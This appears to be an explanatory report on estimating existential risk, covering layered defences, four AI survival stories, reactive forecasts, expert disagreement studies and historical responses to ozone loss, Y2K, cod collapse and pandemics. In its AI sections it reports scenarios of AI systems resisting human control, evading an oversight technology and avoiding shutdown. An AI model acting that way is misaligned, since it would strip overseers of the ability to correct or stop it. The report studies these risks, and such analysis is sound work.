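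Covid gave Ord evidence about human response. He had written that people would unite against a clear and present danger, and they did, but for only a few months. He was also disappointed by how little Britain and America then spent on preparing for future pandemics. But several vaccines were ready within a year, when the expert consensus had been that one would take at least a couple of years. Someone estimating how people would respond to a worse pandemic should probably become more hopeful about the science and less so about the politics. A single figure for "human response" would hide that difference.

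### Three layers of defence

An estimator can make her assumptions about human response easier to see by asking how people might stop a disaster at each stage. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from happening. Response, which has a narrower meaning in the paper than in the rest of this report, stops a catastrophe from becoming global. Resilience keeps a global catastrophe from wiping out humanity, for example because some people live in isolated places or have several years of stored food.

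An extinction risk has to get through all three layers. If *c* is the chance that it gets past prevention, *g* the chance that it then becomes global and *e* the chance that it then causes extinction, the total probability is:

p = c × g × e

For example, if *c* is 10%, *g* is 20% and *e* is 5%, then *p* is 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000. Human action affects every stage, so an estimator who expected better vaccines could lower *g* without changing *c* or *e*.

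A calculation like this doesn't assume that the layers fail independently, though people sometimes object that it does. *g* is the chance that the second layer fails if prevention has failed, and *e* is the chance that the third fails if both earlier layers have. An estimator who uses each layer's average failure rate instead will go wrong.

Suppose the world has an equal chance of being governed well or badly when some danger arises. Each layer has a 10% chance of failing under good government and a 50% chance under bad government. The chance that all three layers fail is then 0.1% under good government and 12.5% under bad government, which averages to 6.3%. Multiplying the three average failure rates of 30% gives only 2.7%, because it treats the failures as independent. If prevention has failed, the world is probably badly governed, so the later layers are more likely to fail too.

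Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give a real example of one disaster weakening the defences against another. In the deadliest accident in aviation history, two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack elsewhere had forced planes to divert to that airport, and the congestion stopped them from using separate routes for taxiing and take-off.

They acknowledge that their analysis leaves out such interactions between layers. Travel restrictions during a pandemic might contain the disease but slow research on a treatment. A response can therefore strengthen one layer and weaken another, and an estimator who counts only the benefit will underestimate the risk.

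The formula also helps people decide where to spend money. Halving any one of the three probabilities halves the total, so people should look for the layer whose failure rate they can halve most cheaply. If a large asteroid hits Earth, it is almost certain to cause a global catastrophe, so *g* is close to 100% and very hard to reduce. It makes more sense to deflect asteroids beforehand and store food for afterwards. An epidemic starts small and grows, so people have many more chances to intervene, especially if they notice it early.

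The model covers only extinction, so it excludes a lasting tyranny that people survive. It also provides no way to choose the numbers that go into it, so Popper's argument still applies to any figure that depends on medicines nobody has invented yet.

### Four ways of surviving AI

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, apply the same kind of calculation to AI, but they begin with the ways humanity might survive. They think there are four main ones:

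- Technical plateau: the science proves too hard, and nobody builds AI powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans research that would make AI that powerful.
- Alignment: people build extremely powerful AI, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any AI that does have destructive goals.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. "Destroyed" here includes near-extinction and losing the ability to make meaningful choices, and the period is a few thousand years, so the results aren't directly comparable with Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 for a century.

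To get the probability of destruction, they multiply the chance that each story fails, given that the earlier ones have already failed. They illustrate this with several imaginary people:

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
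| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |

The first four columns give each story's chance of success. For the alignment fan, the calculation is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.216.

Modest disagreements about each story multiply into enormous ones about the result. The pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. A hesitant pessimist who gives each story between a 5% and a 25% chance of success ends up with a chance of destruction between about 32% and 81%. (The paper gives the lower figure as 24%, which seems to be a slip, since 0.75⁴ is 0.316.)

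This method also shows roughly how much of an estimate depends on human response. A technical plateau requires no such response, but people would have to bring about a ban or oversight. If we remove the ban and oversight from the alignment fan's estimate and keep her other figures, her chance of destruction rises to 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%. So she expects bans and oversight to cut the risk by more than half. Alignment would also depend partly on human effort, so the figure with no human response at all would be higher still.

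Cappelen and colleagues think each story faces a serious difficulty. AI is attracting a lot of money and talent, which makes a technical plateau less likely. A ban would need worldwide agreement, even though each country and company would gain by continuing. Powerful AI systems might compete with us for resources or resist our control. Oversight would have to be extremely reliable for a very long time, because an oversight system with a 0.1% chance of failing each year would have about a 63% chance of failing within a thousand years, unless people kept improving it.

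They conclude that the chance of destruction is significant, meaning at least 5%. If someone gives the two plateaus at most an 80% chance between them, she must give alignment or oversight more than a 75% chance of succeeding if neither plateau happens, to keep the total below 5%. They consider this a strong commitment, but Deutsch's followers might not, since they expect people to solve soluble problems.

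The critics could also extend the calculation to include ways of surviving that nobody has imagined yet, which the four stories leave out. Cappelen and colleagues accept that one could add "other survival stories", but see no obvious reason why this would vindicate the strong optimist. The arithmetic mostly supports them. If the moderate optimist adds a fifth story with a 50% chance of success, her risk estimate falls from 6.25% to about 3.1%. To match the strong optimist's 0.01%, the fifth story would need a 99.84% chance.

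But someone who feels unsure about everything may give a 50% chance to each new story about how people could prevent a catastrophe, and so halve her estimate of the risk each time she thinks of another. Ten stories would bring it below 0.1%. She might reach the opposite result by listing ten things that must all go right for humanity to survive and giving each a 50% chance. Breaking a question into parts is useful only if she has some reason for the number she gives each part.

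The stories can also interfere with one another. In one scenario from the paper, an AI system built in 2030 could destroy a small city, but a safety technology stops it. Since no disaster happens, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. Successful oversight prevented a survivable accident that might have led to a ban. The paper recommends preparing to use accidents and near misses to win support for a ban, which would make later correction more likely. It does not conclude that people should let accidents happen, since any particular accident might do great harm without leading to a ban.

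### When people react to the forecast

A self-defeating forecast becomes false because people act on it, but some forecasts remain true after people have reacted, as the earlier example of a 21% forecast showed. Simple algebra can find one. Suppose that when a forecaster announces a probability *p*, people react in a way that makes the true risk:

r = 0.5 − 0.6p

To find the forecast that remains true, she sets *r* equal to *p*. This gives 1.6*p* = 0.5, so *p* is 31.25%. Mathematicians call such a number a fixed point.

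She might find the right forecast by trial and error. If she starts at 50% and each new forecast is the risk that resulted from the last one, her forecasts go 50%, 20%, 38%, 27%, 34%, and settle towards 31.25%. This works because people react mildly enough that each extra point in the forecast lowers the risk by less than a point. If it lowered the risk by more than a point, her forecasts would swing further and further from the right answer, even though one existed.

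A public forecast can be correct even though people react to it. *The Predictability of Social Events*, by the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed this in 1954. Herbert Simon's *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions*, published the same year, showed it for polls that influence how people vote. Both results require that reactions change without jumps as the forecast changes. If we plot the true risk against the announced risk, each from 0 to 1, an unbroken line from the left side of the graph to the right must meet the diagonal, where the announced risk equals the true risk.

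A forecaster may have no correct estimate to announce if the response to her estimate changes abruptly at some threshold. Suppose a government acts only if the announced risk is above 30%, and that acting would cut the true risk from 50% to 5%. If she announces 30% or less, the government does nothing and the risk is 50%. If she announces more than 30%, the government acts and the risk is 5%.

This example depends on her knowing exactly how high a forecast would make the government act. If she thinks the threshold could be anywhere between 20% and 40%, with every value equally likely, the chance of action rises gradually with her forecast. At a forecast of about 29%, the government has a 46% chance of acting and the average risk is also about 29%, so there is no longer a gap between her forecast and the risk. In practice, most forecasters have so little influence that their figures barely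 change the risk, so this problem matters mainly for forecasts that governments are likely to follow.

Conditional forecasts avoid the difficulty even with a sharp threshold. A forecast that the risk is 50% if the government does nothing and 5% if it acts stays true whatever the government decides.

Separate estimates of the risk with and without a particular response are more useful for making decisions than a single all-things-considered estimate. Suppose astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth and everyone was certain that engineers would deflect it. The all-things-considered risk would be almost zero, but cancelling the mission for that reason would be disastrous. A minister deciding whether to go ahead needs to know what would happen in each case, rather than the average of the two.

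A forecaster has to word the condition carefully, because governments tend to act when a danger already looks serious. Streets with fire engines have more fires than other streets, but the engines didn't start them. Similarly, a forecaster who learns that governments have imposed emergency controls on a virus might become more worried about it, even if she thinks the controls will help. She should therefore compare her estimates of what would happen in the present situation if the government acted and if it didn't.

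With AI, it is hard to say what "doing nothing" would mean. A reader commenting on an essay by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, points out that companies already try to make their systems controllable because customers want products that do as they are told. Safety work is therefore part of ordinary business, and there is no clear baseline without it. Forecasters can still compare two specific policies, such as requiring outside safety tests and not requiring them, so the reader goes too far in concluding that the whole probabilistic approach to AI risk is useless. But the lack of a clear baseline is a good reason to distrust any figure for AI that claims to assume no response.

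### What forecasters expect people to do

The Forecasting Research Institute has studied why forecasters disagree about existential risk. In a tournament between June and October 2022, it asked subject experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events, to debate a range of dangers. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much.

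In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried to find out why people disagree about the danger from AI, in a study reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 sceptics, including nine superforecasters, and 11 people who were worried, mostly AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject well. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried participant spent 31.

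The two groups' estimates of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 changed little. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so the gap probably didn't come from simple misunderstanding. One of the best questions they found was whether independent testers would discover dangerous abilities such as avoiding shutdown, but learning the answer would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

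Rosenberg and colleagues list four longer-term expectations that contributed to the disagreement. One was how adequately society would respond to dangers from advanced AI. The others were how soon AI would far surpass humans, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, and how hard it would be for AI to kill everyone.

Deutsch would agree with some of the sceptics' arguments. One sceptic wrote that AI experts underestimate the guardrails people will probably build. A worried participant, asked to summarise the sceptics' best case, wrote that people will notice dangers before they become critical and can deal with them then. The worried group answered that alignment is a hard problem nobody knows how to solve, and that companies have strong incentives to be careless.

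Another set of answers shows roughly where the two groups differed. The median worried participant gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within some five-year period before 2100, and the median sceptic gave 1%. Dividing the groups' final median estimates of existential catastrophe by these figures suggests that the worried group thought such a disaster would become existential about 60% of the time, and the sceptics about 12% of the time. Dividing medians is crude, but the results suggest that the groups differed by a factor of about five on resilience and 32 on whether the mass killing would happen.

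The time available for a response may matter too. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. People who expect four more centuries can reasonably expect many more chances to correct mistakes. The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad.

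Six worried participants lowered their forecasts during the study, and none raised theirs. Three of the six cited policy responses, since governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in research now seemed more likely. Another went from 25% to 20% because people had taken the risk even more seriously than they had expected. The third went from 21% to 18% and admitted they hadn't really included regulation in their original estimate.

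That admission directly supports the critics' charge. An all-things-considered estimate should fall when governments do more than expected and rise when they do less. The participant who went from 25% to 20% was updating this way. But an estimator who left out the human response will lower her figure every time people do something sensible, even if it was easy to predict. Six estimates fell and none rose, which might suggest that others had made the same mistake, but this is weak evidence because they were all reacting to the same few months of news.

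These studies record what small groups thought in 2022 and 2023, and AI has changed a lot since then. The study's funder, Open Philanthropy, recommended most of the worried participants, and the researchers chose both groups because they disagreed, so we can't infer from the size of the gap how much forecasters in general disagree.

### Whether the numbers have any basis

Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable for governments to use. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom because of an estimate has to be able to justify the estimate to those people. They don't object to such probabilities in principle, and they are happy for researchers and companies to make forecasts.

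In "AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider three ways to justify an estimate of existential risk from AI. A forecaster could count similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing in the past is much like losing control of a superintelligent machine. She could use a well-tested theory, as astronomers do when they combine records of small asteroid impacts with physics to estimate the danger from large ones, but no such theory covers technological progress and government. That leaves personal judgement, and they describe the resulting probabilities as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

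Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record of predicting ordinary events, which forecasters often cite in defence of some people's judgement, is almost no evidence of skill at predicting very rare ones. They imagine a perfect forecaster and a second who is just as good except that she never gives a probability below 1%. The second forecaster would exaggerate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000, yet showing reliably that she was worse would take about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring method and about a trillion under another.

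They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about catastrophe are more likely to take up forecasting it. One common scoring rule infinitely penalizes forecasters who assign zero probability to an event that then happens, which encourages unsure forecasters to choose the higher end of their range.

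The Forecasting Research Institute's own work is further evidence that these numbers can be unreliable. When it asked people in a 2023 survey for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for the chance in the form "1 in X", the median was about 750,000 times lower. Those respondents probably had no definite probability in mind.

Karger, who co-wrote the 2023 study, accepts that the experts and the superforecasters might both be wrong, but he still makes a modest case for publishing estimates. He thinks that without a reference set of probabilities, people find it much harder to say where they disagree in a complicated policy debate. Rosenberg and colleagues also mention some evidence that judgement can be useful over longer periods. In work by Tetlock and others, experts predicting slow changes in world politics up to 25 years ahead did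 better than simple extrapolation on some kinds of question, though they were much less accurate than over two years. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that people can forecast extinction in 2100.

Another reply is that not knowing the size of the risk supports neither side. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asks how they can say that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary, and would probably increase existential risk, if nobody can estimate that risk. They answer that people who want to limit others' freedom bear the burden of proof. This is a reasonable rule for everyday regulation, but it is a view about who should bear the risk of a mistake and gives no evidence that existential risk is small. They recommend policies that would help even if the danger were negligible. The reader sensibly adds that governments should also check whether those policies would be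 adequate if the danger were large.

The precise number may sometimes matter less than the argument suggests. One of the sceptics in the 2023 study thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying as to a 25% chance, because both were far too high. But this reasoning works only if the 1% estimate is credible, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can distinguish a 1% risk from a one-in-a-million risk.

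Their objection is strongest against an unexplained total such as "10%". They say forecasters should explain the process and evidence behind a forecast. An estimator can do much of this by publishing her figure for each layer of defence and for each policy a government might adopt. A virologist could then dispute her estimate of the chance that an outbreak is contained, and a diplomat her estimate of the chance that a treaty is agreed, without either needing a view on the overall existential risk.

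## How well people have met dangers they foresaw

How people responded to earlier dangers can help in estimating how they will respond to new ones. In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, the philosopher Stefan Schubert (2016) argues that forecasters often underestimate how far people will act to avoid a disaster. He calls this sleepwalk bias because such forecasts assume people will sleepwalk into the danger. His examples include Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to avert a bloody revolution, and predictions of environmental disasters, resource shortages and computer failures in the year 2000. He thinks most or all of these could have ended in catastrophe if people hadn't worked hard to prevent it.

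Schubert suggests two causes. First, extending a trend is easier than working out how people will act to stop it. Second, people confuse forecasts, which describe what the speaker expects to happen, with warnings, which describe what will happen unless somebody acts. A warning mistaken for a forecast sounds too pessimistic.

He adds that speakers may have a reason to blur the two. When everyone knows that somebody will act, a warning that disaster will come if nobody does is less alarming than a forecast that disaster is likely. People who want action may therefore prefer the forecast, even though that action could prove them wrong.

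Schubert claims only that people on average expect more sleepwalking than actually happens. He says researchers who study existential risk may share this bias, but they have thought about the subject a lot and may have overcome it or even overcorrected. He also warns against using the bias as a reason to work less on these risks, since an optimistic forecast can prove wrong if it leads people to do less about the danger.

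### When people do sleepwalk

In response to comments on his post, Schubert added five conditions that make people more likely to sleepwalk into a disaster:

- It arrives too fast for them to react.
- It is unclear whether it will happen, or the people who could act can't easily observe it. He gives the financial crisis of 2008 as an example, and possibly AGI.
- They can see it, but it isn't vivid enough, especially to voters, to override more immediate concerns. Climate change is his example.
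- Conflicts get in the way, as in the First World War, or each party hopes that others will bear the expense, as with climate change.
- The problem is technically harder than they first thought.

He suspects that forecasters don't distinguish enough between dangers that meet these five conditions and dangers that don't, and so expect a similar amount of sleepwalking everywhere when the real amount varies widely. An engineered virus, for example, could meet most of the conditions, while a distant asteroid meets hardly any. So someone who thinks risk estimates are generally too gloomy shouldn't cut them all by the same fraction.

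A commenter objected that people also make the opposite mistake of overestimating how well others will respond to danger. Diplomats had more than a month to prevent the First World War and failed. The crew of the Titanic had over two and a half hours to fill the lifeboats and launched many of them partly empty. Schubert replied that these cases may show only that people failed to respond adequately. To show the opposite bias, the commenter would need evidence that people at the time wrongly predicted that somebody would act.

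Another commenter quotes the cartoonist Scott Adams, whose "law of slow-moving disasters" is the much stronger claim that people always find a way to avoid a slow disaster they can see coming. His examples are the famine that Malthus predicted, global nuclear war, running out of oil and the collapse of the American economy under its debts.

Schubert distinguishes his claim from Adams's law, which allows no exceptions and would be refuted by a single slow, foreseen disaster. He says sleepwalk bias is one reason to think forecasts too pessimistic, but other reasons might outweigh it, so forecasts of existential risk could still be too optimistic overall. One reader doubted that many of Schubert's examples had ever been real disasters in the making. Another pointed out that the Soviet Union's peaceful collapse surprised nearly everyone, so it is odd to say that people saw nuclear war coming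 and found a way to avoid it.

### Disasters that did not happen

A feared disaster may not happen even if nobody prevents it, as with the asteroid 2024 YR4. We can credit people's response only if we have some evidence of what would have happened without it.

| | People took strong action | People did little |
|---|---|---|
| The danger was real | Often no disaster | Disaster |
| The danger was not real | No disaster | No disaster |

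Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman, argued in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798) that an unchecked population doubles every 25 years, while food production grows only by a fixed amount in the same time. If nothing checked population, after 225 years there would be 512 times as many people and only ten times as much food. Malthus expected hunger and disease, or later marriages, to hold population down. As a commenter on Schubert's post points out, he did not say that it had to grow without limit.

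By 2023, when the 225 years ended, the world's population had grown about eightfold, and people on average ate better than in 1798. Farmers had adopted new crops, machines and artificial fertiliser, and parents in most countries were choosing to have fewer children. *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025) argues that Malthus generalised from trends that have so far happened only once in each society. According to the essay, population should peak at around 10.5 billion later this century, and farmers can already grow enough food for that many people.

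The case of Malthus supports Deutsch's complaint that forecasters leave out future discoveries. It is weaker evidence of how people respond to warnings, because most of the farmers and parents who kept his forecast from coming true were not responding to it.

Paul Ehrlich, an American biologist, made a much less conditional forecast in *The Population Bomb* (1968). He wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". But the plant breeder Norman Borlaug had already been developing better wheat in Mexico since 1944, and India had imported 18,000 tonnes of the seed in 1966. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. Famines killed millions of people in the 1970s, far fewer than Ehrlich had forecast.

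Ehrlich's famine prediction is probably the best example of sleepwalk bias, since he considered a response and dismissed it. But nobody knows how many people would have starved without the new wheat, so we can't tell how much of his error came from underestimating the response and how much from exaggerating the danger.

The American Interest's *Doing What Comes Naturally* (2010) includes the population bomb in a series of "Malthusian" panics and cites that series as a reason not to despair about the climate. Repeated false alarms about food are a good reason to doubt the next one, but a weaker reason to doubt warnings about weapons. When food is scarce, its price rises and farmers gain by growing more, but no similar incentive leads rival armies to disarm when weapons become more dangerous.

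The year 2000 problem, or Y2K, arose because many computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year and so would mistake 2000 for 1900. Engineers warned that these programs would fail unless somebody repaired them. In popular accounts, this often became an unconditional forecast that the lights would go out and banks would stop working. Some programmers had noticed the problem decades earlier, but most organisations repaired their systems only in the second half of the 1990s. Common estimates of the worldwide cost start at around $300 billion, and very little went wrong when the date arrived.

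Schubert thinks action averted the disaster, while Huber, in *The Bug That Didn't Bark*, thinks no disaster was coming. Huber proposes a general law that any technological catastrophe a television newsreader can foresee will not happen. Some evidence supports him, since countries such as Italy prepared much less than the United States and also had few problems. But those countries used some of the same software, which its makers had already repaired, and they generally depended less on computers.

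Faults that people missed show that the Y2K bug was real. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Repairs made beforehand probably prevented a great many failures of this kind. Even without them, civilisation probably would not have collapsed, since engineers could have repaired many of the broken systems within days. Y2K was also unusually easy to respond to, because everyone knew the exact date and each company could protect itself by repairing its own machines.

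### The ozone layer

The response to ozone loss is better evidence that people can respond to a global danger. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Ozone blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. Their forecast described what would happen if people kept releasing the gases. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but production elsewhere continued. In 1985, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, soon called the ozone hole. Two years later, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut CFC production, and they strengthened it several times as the evidence improved. Rich countries had stopped making nearly all CFCs by 1996, 22 years after the first warning.

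In *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) simulated in detail a world that never regulated CFCs. In the simulation, ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics held steady until about 2053 and then collapsed almost to zero by 2058. By 2060, the ultraviolet radiation that burns skin had more than doubled in summer at northern mid-latitudes, which include most of Europe and the United States. These results depend on a model, but it uses well-tested chemistry, and the collapse over the tropics comes from processes scientists have already observed over Antarctica.

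The response to ozone depletion seems to be working. According to the UN's weather agency, WMO (2026), the 2025 ozone hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. At its worst it was short of 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010. The size of the hole also depends on each year's weather, so a single good year is weak evidence of recovery. Kovac reports in *The hole in the ozone layer is healing* that extreme weather may be slowing the recovery.

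Richard Stolarski, one of the scientists who ran the simulation, told NASA Earth Observatory that he hadn't expected the treaty to work as well as it has, though he admitted he had been naive about the politics. He understood the danger as well as almost anyone and still underestimated the response, as Schubert would predict.

People were also lucky. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out in his Nobel lecture that manufacturers could have used bromine instead of chlorine in these gases. Bromine destroys ozone far more effectively. He thought the result would have been a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, probably before chemists understood the cause. The same scientists and governments would then have faced a disaster that arrived too fast, which is Schubert's first condition.

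### Harms that came despite the warnings

The northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador had supported a fishery for nearly 500 years. Catches peaked at about 800,000 tonnes in 1968, when foreign factory trawlers were taking most of the fish, and then fell sharply. In 1977 Canada took control of the waters within 200 nautical miles of its coast and expected the cod to recover. During the 1980s, inshore fishermen warned that they were catching fewer and smaller fish. Government scientists relied partly on the catch rates of offshore trawlers, which stayed high because their crews could find the dense shoals that remained.

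By 1989, the scientists had realised that they had overestimated the stock of northern cod. They calculated that the government could meet its own target for sustainable fishing only if it limited the year's catch to about 125,000 tonnes. The government feared job losses, so it set the limit at 235,000 tonnes. It then reduced the limit only gradually, and in July 1992 it had to ban commercial fishing for northern cod. About 30,000 people lost their work. Biologists disagree about how much unusually cold water contributed to the collapse.

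The cod collapse refutes Adams's law, unless he would deny that people saw it coming. Fishermen had been warning the government for several years, and by the end its own scientists agreed with them. The government eventually corrected the mistake by banning cod fishing, but the ban lasted 32 years before a small commercial fishery reopened in 2024. A smaller catch in 1989 would have put far fewer people out of work than the ban did.

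With climate change, people have had much longer to respond. In 1988, the NASA scientist James Hansen published warming forecasts for three emissions paths. Two years later, the UN climate panel forecast that if people carried on as usual, the world would warm by about 0.3°C per decade (with a range of 0.2°C to 0.5°C). It has since warmed by a little over 0.2°C per decade. Governments agreed a climate treaty in 1992 and major additions to it in 1997 and 2015, and the price of solar panels fell by about 90% in the 2010s. Even so, yearly global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 60% higher than in 1990.

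Adams was also optimistic about the climate. FreedomWorks' *The Future?*, a page from an American campaign group, quotes him as saying that no climate model can predict human resourcefulness. That is true, but Hansen and the UN panel didn't need to predict it, because they forecast what would happen under given conditions. Some of the harm they foresaw has since occurred, and human resourcefulness has probably prevented some of the rest.

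Commenters on Schubert's post disagree about whether climate change counts as a disaster. One lists it among the disasters that happened despite warnings, another asks in disbelief whether any disaster did happen, and a third replies that it is still going on and points to the coral reefs. Adams could count the same facts as a success as long as civilisation survives. Anyone testing his law would need to decide what counts as a disaster before looking at the outcome.

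A Wilson Center report on slow threats reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to Adams. It argues that slow problems seldom move people to act even when they attract attention, because human brains did not evolve to notice large dangers that develop gradually. This explanation fits cod and climate change better than ozone, but it can't be complete, because people have the same brains in all three cases. CFCs had only a few big makers, which could switch to substitutes, whereas replacing fossil fuels means changing how nearly everyone travels, heats their home and makes things.

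Public health experts had warned about a pandemic for years before Covid-19. In September 2019, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an expert group set up by the World Health Organization and the World Bank, warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people. It gave no probability or date, but said that the world was not prepared. In 2016, British officials had rehearsed their response to a severe flu pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and found that their plans could not cope with one.

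After the SARS outbreak of 2003, governments took some steps to prepare for a pandemic. They revised the international rules on reporting disease, and several countries stockpiled flu drugs. Much of this planning assumed that the next pandemic would be influenza. Covid-19 spread worldwide within about three months, and the World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, including indirect deaths.

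South Korea did much better in the first year than most countries in Europe. In 2015, an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, had killed 38 people there. The government then changed the law so that laboratories could use new tests quickly in an emergency. In the earlier model's terms, the MERS outbreak was a survivable warning that led to a fix. Britain had only a rehearsal, which was not enough to make officials apply its lessons. Recent painful experience seems to have prompted more action than foresight did, which is worrying for dangers that would give no such experience beforehand.

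Social Science Space (2020) argued early in the pandemic that emergencies become disasters because people ignore the first warnings out of a kind of inertia, carrying on with what they are doing until something forces them to change. Its examples include the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform and the capsizing of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise. Someone who studies only disasters will find ignored warnings almost everywhere, because heeded warnings led to no disaster. Adams makes the opposite mistake by listing mostly disasters that never happened.

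### Nuclear near misses

Nuclear war is the hardest of Adams's examples to judge, because people came close to it several times. In November 1979, a training program on the computers of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, displayed a massive Soviet attack on screens. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip caused another false alarm. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that five American missiles had been launched. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that a real attack would involve many more and reported the warning as a false alarm.

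People corrected some of these faults. After the 1979 alarm, for example, NORAD built a separate site for testing software. But the lack of a nuclear war since then doesn't show that the corrections worked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world has been through 20 dangerous crises. In one history, every crisis had a 2.5% chance of starting a war, and people never learned anything. In another, each of the first ten had a 5% chance, and people then learned enough that the last ten carried no risk. The chance of getting through all 20 without a war is about 60% in both histories. Surviving them is therefore not evidence for one history over the other, even though the next crisis would be far more dangerous in the first.

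Surviving these crises is evidence that the risk of war was not very high. If each of the 20 crises had carried a 20% chance of war, the chance of getting through them all would have been about 1%. To learn more, historians have to examine how many safeguards were left when each crisis ended. A commenter on *Nuclear war anthropics* recommends looking thoroughly for more likely explanations before concluding that extremely improbable luck saved us. For example, perhaps most officers would have refused to launch on the evidence of one sensor, in which case Petrov's decision was less remarkable than it seems.

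The blog post *We live in the luckiest timeline* argues that we can learn almost nothing from surviving the Cold War, because we could not be alive in a world where it had wiped everyone out. On this view, we can't use our survival to judge how well governments handle existential dangers. A reader replied that none of the post's examples would have ended humanity. This seems mostly right about the Cold War. If a nuclear war in 1983 had killed 90% of people, more than 400 million survivors could still have remembered it.

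### What survivors can infer from survival

The problem is more serious for events that could have killed everyone. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that estimating such risks from the historical record systematically underestimates them, because we can never find a past event that would have prevented us from existing. They call this unobservable part of history the anthropic shadow. For example, if an asteroid 100 km across had hit Earth within the last million years, no humans would be here to find the crater. The lack of such a crater therefore doesn't show that such impacts are rare.

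Their simplest calculation concerns one enormous volcanic eruption. Let *P* be the chance that the eruption happens in some period, and *Q* the chance that humanity survives if it does. The chance that survivors will find an eruption in their past is:

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If an eruption has a 50% chance of happening (*P*) and people have a 10% chance of surviving it (*Q*), then among 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 have the eruption and people survive on 50 of those. Counting the 500 planets without an eruption, 550 still have people, and 50 of them, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption is 5.5 times as high as the share of survivors who find one.

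This factor grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should take no confidence from the record about events that would certainly kill everyone. They criticise a well-known argument that particle accelerators are safe because Earth and the Moon have survived much more energetic collisions in nature. If such a collision could destroy everything, observers would always find that their planet had survived so far, however great the risk.

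Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, had already looked for a way around this problem. If planet-destroying catastrophes were frequent, most observers should live on planets that formed early, before a catastrophe could happen. Earth formed fairly late, and from this they calculated that such catastrophes happen less than once in a billion years.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, thinks no such correction is necessary. He accepts that, given that people have survived, we should expect their past to contain unusually few eruptions, so the true rate could be higher than the recorded rate. But their long survival is also evidence that eruptions are rare. He argues that these two effects cancel out, and that with a long enough record the observed rate is a reliable guide to the true one.

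Suppose there are 100,000 dangerous planets, where the chance of an eruption in each period is 50%, and 100,000 safer ones, where it is 1 in 11. On both kinds, people have a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. After 11 periods, about 54 of the dangerous planets will have survivors who look back on exactly one eruption, compared with about 3,855 of the safer ones. Those survivors should therefore think they are about 72 times as likely to live on a safer planet as on a dangerous one. They should estimate an eruption rate close to the one they observed, not the dangerous planets' rate, which is 5.5 times higher.

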